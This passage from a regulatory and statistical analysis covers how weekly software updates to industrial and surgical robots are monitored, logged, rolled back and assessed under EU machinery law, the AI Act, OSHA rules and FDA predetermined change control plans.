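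Another recall from the same month shows that a software version can be recorded. RegDataLab's *Z-1428-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026) lists 12 da Vinci 5 consoles with software version P1.2.1, whose image on an external monitor could be lost. The maker could identify these consoles by version, but for the ball screws it had to list individual arms by serial number.

Surgical robots can also leave latent defects in patients. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergency robotic surgery, describes fragments of broken instruments that surgical teams noticed only on later scans. The patient may then need a second operation to remove the fragment, or be kept under observation.

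### Why a doubled injury rate is hard to notice

Suppose the warehouse fleet normally has one incident per 100,000 hours. The 1,000 arms work 140,000 hours a week, so each weekly version should cause 1.4 incidents on average. An update that doubles the rate raises the average to 2.8. If incidents occur independently, the number in a given week follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k incidents with an average of m is:

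P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

The maker can sound an alarm when the week's count reaches some threshold:

| Incidents needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 53% |
| 4 | 5% | 31% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 15% |

With the threshold at five, the alarm would miss the dangerous version in about 85% of weeks. In 23% of weeks, that version would cause one incident or none and look better than average. Lowering the threshold to three would catch the dangerous version in just over half of weeks, but would also cause about nine false alarms a year.

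Counting incidents for longer helps if the version stays the same. The maker needs about six and a half weeks of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled incident rate, with a false alarm risk of about 5%. A fault may well last that long even with weekly updates, since each version usually builds on the one before. But the maker would then know only that the rate had risen at some point, and would have about seven versions to investigate.

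Incidents cannot be traced to a software version through a database that has no version field. The fleet normally has about 73 incidents a year. One bad week adds 1.4 to that total, while chance alone moves it up or down by about 8.5 in a typical year, so no statistical method can recover the effect of version 31 from the yearly total. Surgical reports that identify the robot but not its software have the same limitation. Hsieh and Huang could use such reports to compare injury rates between da Vinci models, but not between software versions.

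Babic and colleagues propose that makers of AI devices tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to training data or to the conditions of use. Quarterly filings would be enough for a device that changes once a year, but with weekly updates each filing would cover 13 versions, and investigators would still need each incident report to state the software version. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had already received new software versions.

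### Staged release and comparison groups

If a staged release starts with ten pallet arms, they work 1,400 hours in the first week. Even at the doubled rate, they would cause an average of only 0.028 incidents, so this stage would almost never reveal the problem. But a disastrous version that caused one incident every 1,000 hours would have a 75% chance of causing at least one among the ten arms that week. Across the whole fleet, it would cause about 140 in a week.

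A staged rollout catches very bad versions but not slightly worse ones. A larger first group would put more people at risk, so the maker does better to keep the group small and collect better information from it.

A comparison group helps with the problem that confused the TruDi and Hugo figures. The maker randomly chooses which arms in each warehouse get version 31 and leaves the rest on version 30. A holiday rush or a batch of weak boxes then affects both groups. However, the maker has to estimate two incident rates instead of comparing one with a known average. With 500 arms on each version, detecting a doubled rate as reliably as before would take around 55 incidents in total, or about half a year.

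### Counting near misses

Near misses can shorten that wait because they are more frequent. If the fleet has 100 near misses for every incident, and both rates double, the same comparison takes about two days. This assumes the 55 events are reasonably independent. If most of them come from one badly marked aisle, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 55.

People seldom report near misses. *From model failure to system harm* cites a set of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which only 4% described one. Robots can record near misses automatically, for example whenever a person enters the protective field while the arm is still moving. The separate safety controller should count them, because an update to the control policy could otherwise change what counts as a near miss. The maker also has to check that near misses and injuries rise together, because a policy that brakes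 later might cause fewer recorded stops but harder collisions.

### What the log should contain

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver stops just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, use the case to argue that workers need to be able to trace failures.

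A useful log entry for the pallet arm would identify the control policy, perception software, safety settings, monitor's threshold and any written advice that a coding agent uses. It would also include the sensor readings and commands from the minute before the event. The employer could then copy the software version onto the injury form. The maker should store the data away from the robot so that the next update cannot overwrite it.

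With these readings, engineers can replay the event by giving both versions the same camera images and comparing the movements they produce. If version 30 would have swung just as wide, the update probably did not cause the collision. The replay becomes unreliable once the two versions move differently, because the camera would then have recorded different images. Some policies also vary from run to run, as Yu's did, so engineers need to replay the event many times.

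### What rollback can undo

Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version. On a warehouse arm it takes minutes and costs little, so the maker can reasonably do it on weak evidence. If version 31 is 10% faster, a needless rollback loses that gain until the maker restores the update. The threshold of three incidents is therefore more attractive than it looks in the table, since nine false alarms a year may be acceptable in exchange for catching over half of the bad weeks.

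To roll back an update, the maker has to restore everything that changed with the policy, including the monitor's threshold and any saved advice. It also has to check that the old version still suits the site, which may have a new conveyor by then. For robots that learn during operation, someone must have saved a complete copy before the learning began. A surgical team can't safely switch versions halfway through a cut, so the rollback has to wait until the robot is clear of the patient.

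Reinstalling an earlier software version does not repair holes that a faulty version has already drilled. Suppose a fleet of aircraft maintenance robots drills 2,000 holes a week and the first crack appears after 35 weeks. If mechanics can tell from the log that only one version, in use for a week, drilled too wide, they have 2,000 holes to measure. Without version records, they have to measure all 70,000, and the aircraft may have to stay on the ground while they work. Similarly, a hospital would have to identify the patients the faulty version had operated on and call them back for scans.

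## Workplace machinery law: when an update counts as a new machine

Many of the records that could link a badly drilled hole to one software version are voluntary today. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require makers of workplace robots to keep some of them. The regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, also defines when a change is serious enough that someone has to assess the machine again.

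Under both laws, a maker must show before sale that its machine meets a list of essential health and safety requirements. It assesses the risks, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. For most machines, the maker does all of this itself, but a few categories need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

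The old directive did not cover later changes to a machine. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the draft law, points out that people commonly modify machines to add a function or improve performance, and that a modified machine may no longer meet the requirements. Almost every update to a control policy has one of these two aims.

### What counts as a substantial modification

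The new law's answer is the substantial modification, a change that makes whoever carries it out responsible for the machine as if they had built it. A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The maker did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
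4. It makes further protection necessary. This must be either a guard or protective device that requires a change to the existing safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The words "digital means" include software, so an update can qualify even if nobody touches the hardware. The other conditions exclude most updates.

The test of whether a change requires further protection is narrow. Suppose a new policy makes the pallet arm swing boxes out over the aisle, and the remedy is to lower its speed there. Nobody has to add a guard or strengthen the base, so the change is probably not a substantial modification, even though it made the arm more dangerous. The definition also seems not to cover latent defects in a robot's work at all. A maintenance robot that drills holes slightly too wide could endanger a plane's passengers, but no guard around the robot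 would prevent that.

The law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, are a little broader. They appear in the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), and refer to "new significant protective measures" without limiting these to two kinds. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot replace it. The recitals also make clear that repair and maintenance are not substantial modifications if the machine still meets the requirements afterwards.

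### Updates that the maker planned

For a fleet with weekly updates, the most important condition for a substantial modification is that the maker did not foresee or plan the change. If the maker planned the weekly retraining, the new versions are not substantial modifications, however much they change the robot.

The definition doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be or when the maker must have made it. If a line in the manual such as "the software may change" were enough, a maker could exempt every future update. A maker could also argue that it has planned every update by the day of release, and so can never substantially modify its own robot.

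The rules on risk assessment are a good reason to reject both arguments. According to the recitals, the assessment should address future software updates that the maker foresees when the machine goes on sale or into use. Nobody can assess an update described only as "a change", so a foreseen update should mean one that the maker described at that time in enough detail to analyse its risks.

The maker of the pallet arm could plan to retrain the arm's grasping policy every week for boxes of up to 20 kilograms, with a top speed of 1 metre per second and braking of at least 2.5 metres per second squared. A version that grips soft boxes differently would be within this plan, but one that lifts two boxes at once and halves the braking would not. This is only the most sensible interpretation of the law, and no court has tested it because the law does not apply yet.

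In their slides on the new law, *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, Launer and Karrasch (2026) likewise advise makers to consider planned updates at the design stage. They also mention the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law that applies from 11 December 2027 and will require makers of connected products to provide security updates for at least five years. Even a maker that would prefer to freeze its software for good will therefore have to plan for some updates.

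The Machinery Regulation excludes planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification, but no authority approves the plan in advance. A maker may therefore discover that its plan was too vague only after an accident, when the authorities ask for the risk assessment. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, changes that the maker specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA authorises similar plans for medical devices.

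The exemption also leaves the maker's other duties in place. Arms it sells later will contain the updated software, and the European Union requires makers to keep series production in conformity when the design changes. If the maker has reason to believe that arms it has already sold do not conform, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If they also present a risk, it must inform the national authorities.

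### Who becomes the manufacturer

A company that carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. It must do a new risk assessment, draw up the documentation and keep it for at least ten years, complete the conformity assessment, and declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies. If the machine is part of a larger line, these duties cover only the machines that the change affects. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

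Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. They count as manufacturers if they modify a machine in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new guards. A dealer who installs an improved grasping policy on a robot arm before delivering it could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties, while a warehouse that installs the same policy itself might not.

A company that builds robots for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A retailer with its own robotics division can therefore plan its own updates, while a competitor that bought similar robots depends on the updates its supplier planned.

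Robots sold before 20 January 2027 can stay in use under the old rules. Launer and Karrasch note that the new law may apply to such a robot once someone substantially modifies it. A pallet arm from 2024 could receive planned updates for years under the old rules, then fall under the new law after one unplanned change.

### Limits on learning

Several of the essential requirements in Annex III of the Regulation apply directly to robots that learn. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. This rule is a legal version of the premise that no update can alter the safety envelope.

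A control system with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" (which the law does not define) must also keep the robot within its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the robot at all times. The risk assessment must cover hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way the behaviour is meant to evolve. Where relevant, the robot must tell operators in an understandable way what it will do and why, which is harder if its behaviour changes every week.

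Under an older principle in the annex, the maker should avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. So if an update speeds up a robot's arm, the maker should consider the strain on the people who have to keep up with it, as well as the risk of a collision.

### Records and how long they last

The European Union requires several kinds of record:

| Record | Contents | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
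| Software identification | The installed software that the machine needs to operate safely | Available at all times |
| Evidence of changes | Interventions in the installed software, and changes to it or its configuration | No period given |
| Version log | Versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and data about interventions | Five years after each upload |
| Decision records | Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |
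| Technical documentation | The evidence that the machine complies, including source code where relevant | At least ten years after sale or first use |

Even with a new version every week, the version log would hold only about 260 entries after five years, so it is easy to keep. But it only has to cover "safety software". If the maker does not classify the grasping policy as safety software, the log need not show when version 31 replaced version 30. The evidence of changes should still show that someone altered the software, but the maker could arguably delete it after a month.

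If a hole drilled in March cracked in November, the decision records from March would still exist, but if it cracked after 14 months, they might not. Either way, the records would probably be of little use, because they describe decisions such as whether to stop for a person, not how the robot moved the drill.

The maker keeps the version log and the decision records only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so these provisions give an injured worker no right to see them. The EU's new product liability rules may help. According to Launer and Karrasch, the rules treat software as a product and require a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence when someone has a plausible claim.

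### Is a frozen network self-evolving?

The undefined term matters most for safety functions. Makers must use a notified body for any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and for any such system built into a machine. The obvious example is a person detector trained on camera images, but most trained detectors stop learning before they reach a customer. Whether the rule covers detectors that no longer learn is disputed.

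Launer and Karrasch, who advise machinery makers, think "self-evolving" does not cover a system that has finished training and no longer develops. This is the more natural reading of the term. The recitals also exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a network with fixed weights. And if every trained model were self-evolving, the term would add nothing to the words "using machine learning approaches" beside it.

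In September 2025, Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and AI assurance services, argued for the broader reading. It said the danger comes from how the software acquired its behaviour, because a trained network may respond unpredictably to an image unlike those it was trained on, whether or not its weights still change. On this reading, the rule covers pre-trained networks and even systems that learned by trial and error and were then frozen.

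Some of the recitals support Intertek's position. They justify third-party assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems, and a frozen detector also depends on its training data and is as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. The exclusion for software that cannot learn also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but nobody programmed the rules a trained detector uses to recognise a person.

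Intertek's claim that a frozen model has an inherent capability to adapt is less convincing. The model can handle new images, but so can a hand-written program, and neither changes as a result. Both firms also have a commercial interest, because the narrow reading saves Launer and Karrasch's clients money and the broad one creates more work for Intertek. The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, although the legislature's stated reasons favor the broad one.

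A detector that its maker retrains every week is a harder case for the narrow reading. Each version is frozen when it reaches the robot, so no version evolves by itself. Over a year, though, the detector may change as much as one that learns on the job, but with the learning done on the maker's computers. If the location of the training determined whether a notified body was required, a maker could avoid that requirement by moving the training off the robot. An authority could prevent this by treating the robot and its retraining service as one partially self-evolving system, but the text does not clearly require that.

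The European Commission is writing a guide that could resolve the question. According to IBF Solutions' article *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November. They cover cybersecurity and control systems, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The cybersecurity chapter deals with the provision that requires the version log, but none of the four is about self-evolving behaviour or substantial modification.

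In October, the drafting group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission still planned to publish the full guide by the end of 2026, though it will not be legally binding. For now, a manufacturer whose robot uses machine learning to detect people would be wise to budget for an assessment by a notified body.

### Why machinery left the AI Act's main regime

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety function was due to come under a second set of rules, the AI Act of 2024. The Act treats AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. Whether a robot needs that assessment depends on the Machinery Regulation, so the dispute over self-evolving behaviour also affects which robots contain high-risk AI. If a frozen detector needs no notified body, it will probably fall outside both sets of rules.

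The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation interact. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, such as the classification rule and a provision on testing in real conditions. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

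The legislature made the change because the two laws might overlap. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that both could have applied to a vision system that detects people. After the change, a maker should not have to assess the detector under one law and the complete machine under the other.

That would simplify matters, but the overlap was smaller than it sounds. Before the change, Launer and Karrasch explained that a maker could already put everything into one set of technical documentation and deal with one market surveillance authority. According to another recital of the 2026 regulation, the AI Act's requirements complement product laws "without duplicating them". The better argument for the transfer is that people who know machinery can adapt general AI rules to robots.

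*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN, says the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Trade unions objected that it would leave a gap in protection. Ståhl and Romani's forklift, whose failure nobody can trace, shows why the unions care about the AI Act's logging rules.

The transfer does not by itself postpone those rules. They were due to apply to machinery in August 2027, but the same regulation delayed them to August 2028, both for machinery and for AI in other products. There would be a gap in time only if the Commission missed its deadline. Meanwhile, the existing requirements for control systems, including the version log, apply from January 2027.

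A gap in content is more likely. EUROGIP points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The list of rules the Commission must carry over omits the AI Act's duties for companies that use AI, such as informing workers before introducing a high-risk system at their workplace. The Machinery Regulation applies mainly to manufacturers, so the unions have good reason to worry about what employers will have to do. The list also omits Article 43, so the Commission need not give machinery manufacturers the AI Act's treatment of changes specified in advance.

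### Weekly retraining of the grasping policy

In the simplest of three test cases, the maker retrains the pallet arm's grasping policy every week and does not change the separate stop circuits. The maker described this retraining, including its limits on speed and load, in the original risk assessment, so the updates are not substantial modifications. Grasping is not normally a safety function, so the maker needs no notified body even under the broad reading of self-evolving behaviour.

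The maker can lose this advantage through its own risk assessment. If the maker relies on the learned policy's careful grip to stop boxes falling on people, and does not keep people out of the area below, the grip arguably becomes a protective measure, and the network providing it would be ensuring a safety function.

Annex III requires control systems to prevent a held object from falling. If version 31 drops twice as many boxes as version 30, the arm may no longer meet this requirement, even though nobody has substantially modified it. The maker would then have to correct the fault, for instance by reinstalling version 30. The law permits the weekly updates but does not specify how many successful picks are enough to show that version 31 still complies.

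### A coding agent that raises speeds

In the second case, a warehouse operator lets a coding agent tune its robot arms, and the agent raises their top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The supplier never planned for this speed. With the values Parma and colleagues used, the protective field needs a radius of 2.87 metres instead of 1.48.

The risk has clearly increased, so whether the update is a substantial modification depends on the remedy. If the existing scanner can cover the larger area, the operator only has to change a setting, which probably doesn't count as adding a protective device. If a conveyor blocks the scanner's view, the operator has to add another scanner and connect it to the safety controls, which makes the update a substantial modification. The same is true if the faster arm needs a stronger mounting to keep it from tipping over, which is possible because doubling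 the arm's speed quadruples its kinetic energy.

The law refers to a "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification. A coding agent is neither, so the duties would fall on the company that runs it. The company would have to assess the arms and sign the declaration before using them at the new speed. If the agent proposes a new speed every night, someone has to check each morning whether that speed requires further protection.

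The supplier may also be at fault, because a robot that complies with Annex III should prevent operators from changing settings where this could lead to a hazardous situation. If the agent could double the speed while the protective field stayed the same, the supplier probably failed to lock a limit that it should have. It is safest for the supplier to specify a permitted speed range that the separate safety controller enforces.

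The outcome could differ for a retailer that builds its own robots. If its engineers had included an arm speed of 2 metres per second in their original plan and risk assessment, the same change would not be a substantial modification, even though the arm would move just as fast and need a protective field of the same size.

### A retrained person detector

The last case is an update to a network that finds people in camera images and stops the arm. Retraining this network changes the safety function itself. The maker needs a notified body under the broad reading, but under the narrow reading that depends partly on how the detector was placed on the market.

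The European Union's rules put protective devices that detect people on a separate list, whether or not they use AI. A maker may assess such a device itself only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that the EU accepts as a way of showing compliance) that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP notes that the harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. A company that sells a learned detector separately may therefore need a notified body to assess it, even under the narrow reading of "self-evolving". If a robot maker builds the same detector into its own arm, the separate list may not apply, and the need for a notified body would then depend on what "self-evolving" means.

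The maker can choose between several procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design and certifies it. Later changes that may affect compliance need further approval, so weekly retraining could require up to 52 approvals a year. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the maker's system for designing, producing and testing its products. This looks more practical for frequent updates because the maker can submit its tests and promotion rule as part of that system. It would work only if the notified body trusted the process enough not to examine every version in detail.

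A serious weakness of the definition is that it leaves doubt about whether the warehouse operator makes a substantial modification by retraining the detector on its own camera footage. The supplier did not plan the change, and the risk rises if the new network misses more people. But the natural remedy is to reinstall the old network, which adds no guard or protective device, so the operator could argue that it had not made a substantial modification. An authority could reply that a detector that misses people makes another protective device necessary, and that the supplier should in any case have prevented the retraining.

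### The United States

In the United States, no federal agency approves a workplace robot or its updates before use. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes employers mainly responsible for workplace safety. Under its general duty clause, they must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are causing or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has no binding standard specifically for robots. Its inspectors use general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off power before maintenance. Where no specific rule fits, they can use the general duty clause. OSHA must then show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

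The US robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. Employers do not legally have to follow it, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it.

US law is simpler to apply to the coding agent that doubles the arms' speed. The employer has to protect its workers from the faster arms, whether or not the supplier planned the change and whether the remedy is a new scanner or a new setting. This approach avoids the gaps in the EU definition, but it doesn't require anyone to declare beforehand that the arms are safe at their new speed.

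The weekly retraining case is harder for an American employer, who is responsible for workplace hazards even when a supplier sends the new policy overnight. The employer may not know what changed, or even that there was an update. A purchase contract can require the supplier to announce each update and provide its test results, and a sensible employer would insist on this. OSHA cannot order the supplier to recall a faulty version, although an injured worker may be able to sue the supplier under state law.

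OSHA often learns of a problem only after someone has been hurt. Employers must report a work-related death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The report does not have to include the robot's software version.

### Robots that maintain aircraft and nuclear plants

The Machinery Regulation does not cover machines specially designed for nuclear installations if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety. It also excludes aeronautical products to the extent that EU aviation law covers the same requirements. A robot that drills panels in a hangar is not part of the aircraft, so it is probably ordinary machinery. The Machinery Regulation would then protect the mechanic working under the robot, while aviation law governs whether the repaired aircraft may fly.

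The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. A drilling robot's control policy is unlikely to be such a component, even though a mistake in it could weaken the aircraft. An update that makes the robot drill holes too wide could therefore leave the aircraft unfit to fly and still be acceptable under machinery law, because it puts nobody in the hangar at greater risk.

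For inspection robots, ENIQ's qualification method for nuclear plants is better suited to this kind of change. An update that takes the probe outside its qualified ranges voids the qualification, whether or not the robot's maker planned it and even if it makes the robot no more dangerous to people nearby.

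## Medical device law: surgical robot changes approved in advance

EU machinery law exempts planned updates from reassessment, but no authority checks the plan. Under a similar exemption in US medical device law, the maker submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to the FDA, which checks it and authorises it together with the device. The maker may then make the listed changes without a new application.

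### When a software change needs a new application

Most surgical robots enter the US market through an application called a 510(k), which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one. The maker needs a new 510(k) for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, and their makers must generally file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly.

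The maker makes this judgement itself and records its reasons. Separate FDA guidance from 2017 gives a series of questions to help makers decide about software. An update needs no application if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the robot to the specification the FDA cleared. The maker probably needs to apply if the update creates a new way the robot could seriously harm a patient, changes a protection against such harm, or significantly changes how well the robot does its clinical job. The maker has to compare each update with the last version the FDA cleared, so it can't avoid an application by dividing a large change into many small ones.

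An update can significantly affect safety by improving it, for example by halving the number of misplaced cuts. The updates that would most help patients therefore often need an application.

The FDA received an application for the MediBot Needle Driver Uno, a surgical instrument from Parallel Robotics, on 21 January and cleared it on 24 May, 123 days later (FDA, 2026). An automated search that produced one candidate software version a week would produce 17 more in that time.

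### What a plan contains

Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise change plans in December 2022. The agency finalised its recommendations for devices with AI in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, and reissued them in August 2025. The 2025 version has the same three parts, which the 2024 text explains at length. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need an application. The recommendations are not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

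The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the control policy" would be too vague. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will produce, test and install each change. It has four components:

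- **Data.** The maker explains where new data will come from and how it will keep the test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- **Retraining.** The maker identifies the parts of the software that may change and what will trigger a retraining. If the structure of a network may change, the maker justifies each such change.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker fixes the tests, statistics and acceptance limits in advance. If the software drives hardware, the tests have to include the hardware.
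- **Update procedures.** The maker describes how it will install the update, inform users, watch for problems and, where applicable, reinstall an earlier version.

A candidate that misses its acceptance limit stays off the market, and the maker records the failure. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a broken test rig.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

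In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each planned change, alone and in combination. For example, one change might let a camera-holding robot move the camera faster, and another might let it bring the camera closer to the tissue. Each could be acceptable alone, but together they could leave too little time to stop before the lens touches an organ.

### Labels and version numbers

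The label should tell users that the device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan, because an update may change how the device performs. When the maker installs an update, it revises the label to describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. The FDA advises makers not to describe planned changes on the label before making them, since a surgeon might rely on a function the robot does not have yet.

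The plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter. To change the plan, for example by relaxing an acceptance limit, the maker must generally submit a new application. When the maker applies for some other change, it summarises the updates it has already made under the plan, and the FDA does not review them again.

A competitor that wants to show its new robot is equivalent to one with a pre-approved change plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised before any planned changes. It can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

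Makers must give a device a new identifying code when they produce a new version or model, which could help investigators trace an injury to an update. But FDA rules define a version by the limits the maker sets for specifications and performance, so a retrained policy that stays within those limits may keep the old code. The maker therefore still needs a separate log of installed policies.

### Automatic updates and differences between hospitals

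The FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes without human review. It treats these plans as more complex, and suggests that makers limit what an automatic update may do and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. Software may therefore install a new version without a person's approval, but only if the FDA has accepted the rules that replace that person's judgement.

A plan may also let a device develop differently at different hospitals. The maker must explain which local conditions justify this and keep the labelling accurate for each site. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned.

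Local versions make problems harder to detect. If 50 hospitals have their own versions of a policy, each version builds up experience at a fiftieth of the rate of a shared one, and a fault at one hospital may never appear at the others. A single version for all hospitals exposes more patients to a bad update, but the problem shows up sooner.

### What falls outside a plan

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions it is for. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

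| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside an agreed margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
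| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Also detecting collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example is the strictest, because the maker made the planned change and departed from the plan only in how it checked that change. Departing from a plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded". It is then illegal to sell across state lines, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

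### How makers use plans

The clearest surgical example is Moon Surgical's Maestro, a robot that can hold the laparoscope, the camera that shows the surgeon the inside of the body during keyhole surgery. Its ScoPilot software moves the camera by following the surgeon's instruments. Moon Surgical (2025) announced in July 2025 that the FDA had cleared a plan for ScoPilot. According to Medical Device Developments' *FDA approves AI advancements in Moon Surgical's Maestro System*, the plan lets the company develop, test and deploy new versions. The limits inside the plan matter more than its existence, because that description would fit anything from annual retraining to a nightly search for improvements.

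The FDA has cleared other surgical products without a plan for pre-approved changes, including Intuitive's da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, in December 2025. The FDA's May 2026 record for the MediBot needle driver also lists no plan. Intuitive has put AI into the navigation software of another robot, Ion, which steers a thin catheter through the lungs to take tissue samples. A plan could cover retraining that software on more lung scans, because that change is bounded, but not guiding the catheter into a different organ.

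Most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans, which researchers consider a "missed opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The research appeared in JAMA Health Forum as *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). An earlier count by the former FDA official Brendan O'Leary, cited in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, found roughly three dozen authorised devices with such plans.

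Uptake may be low for reasons other than how well plans work. A maker that updates its software once every two years gains little from a plan. A maker may also not know which changes it will want, and if it can't resolve the FDA's objections to a plan, it can withdraw the plan and still have the device authorised. For surgical robots, a simpler reason may be that few are known to use machine learning.

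The FDA is still writing the rules that would matter most for robots. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for all medical devices, with or without AI, among the agency's priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI and surgical robots are among its priorities for fiscal 2027. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups have asked the agency to answer questions about simulation and animal testing in its draft guidance on surgical robots. The answers would affect automated search because a search needs far more trials than anyone could run on animals.

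### A camera assistant improved by automated search

Suppose a hypothetical maker sells a robot that holds the laparoscope and keeps the tips of the surgeon's instruments in the picture. It wants an automated search to find better tracking policies. An entry in its plan might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | New weights, and new values for 12 listed settings, in the policy that turns the positions of the instrument tips into camera movements |
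| Purpose | To lose sight of the instruments less often |
| Fixed | Inputs, patients, intended use, hardware, the surgeon's override, and two limits enforced by a separate controller: a top speed of 20 millimetres per second and a maximum depth set by the surgeon |
| Method | Automated search, which can neither read nor edit the acceptance test |
| Test | 450 runs in an artificial abdomen, where two robot arms repeat instrument movements recorded in real operations that the search has not used |
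| Performance limit | A run fails if a tip leaves the picture for more than two seconds. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is less than 5 percentage points above that of the original version, and of the current one |
| Safety limit | No contact between the camera and the tissue |
| Release | One candidate per test, at most four tests a year with new recordings each time, approval by a named engineer, and the same version for every hospital |

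The test has to move a real camera instead of replaying stored video, because a new policy would have pointed the camera somewhere else.

If the original version fails 45 of the 450 runs (10%), a candidate can fail up to 52 and still pass the performance limit against it, treating the two sets of runs as independent. A candidate that is as good as the original has about an 80% chance of passing, and one whose true failure rate is 5 percentage points higher has about a 5% chance. Passing shows only that a candidate is not much worse than the original, so the maker would still need a promotion test to decide whether it is better.

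With no contacts in 450 runs, the maker can be 95% confident that contact occurs in fewer than 0.7% of runs. The rate could still be as high as one in 150, so the surgeon and the separate controller have to provide most of the protection.

The search might return any of these candidates:

| Candidate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ignores small movements of the instruments, follows large ones sooner and passes the test | The plan admits it |
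| Fails 60 runs | The maker records the failure and does not release it |
| Passes only if the camera may move at 30 millimetres per second | New application, because it changes a fixed limit |
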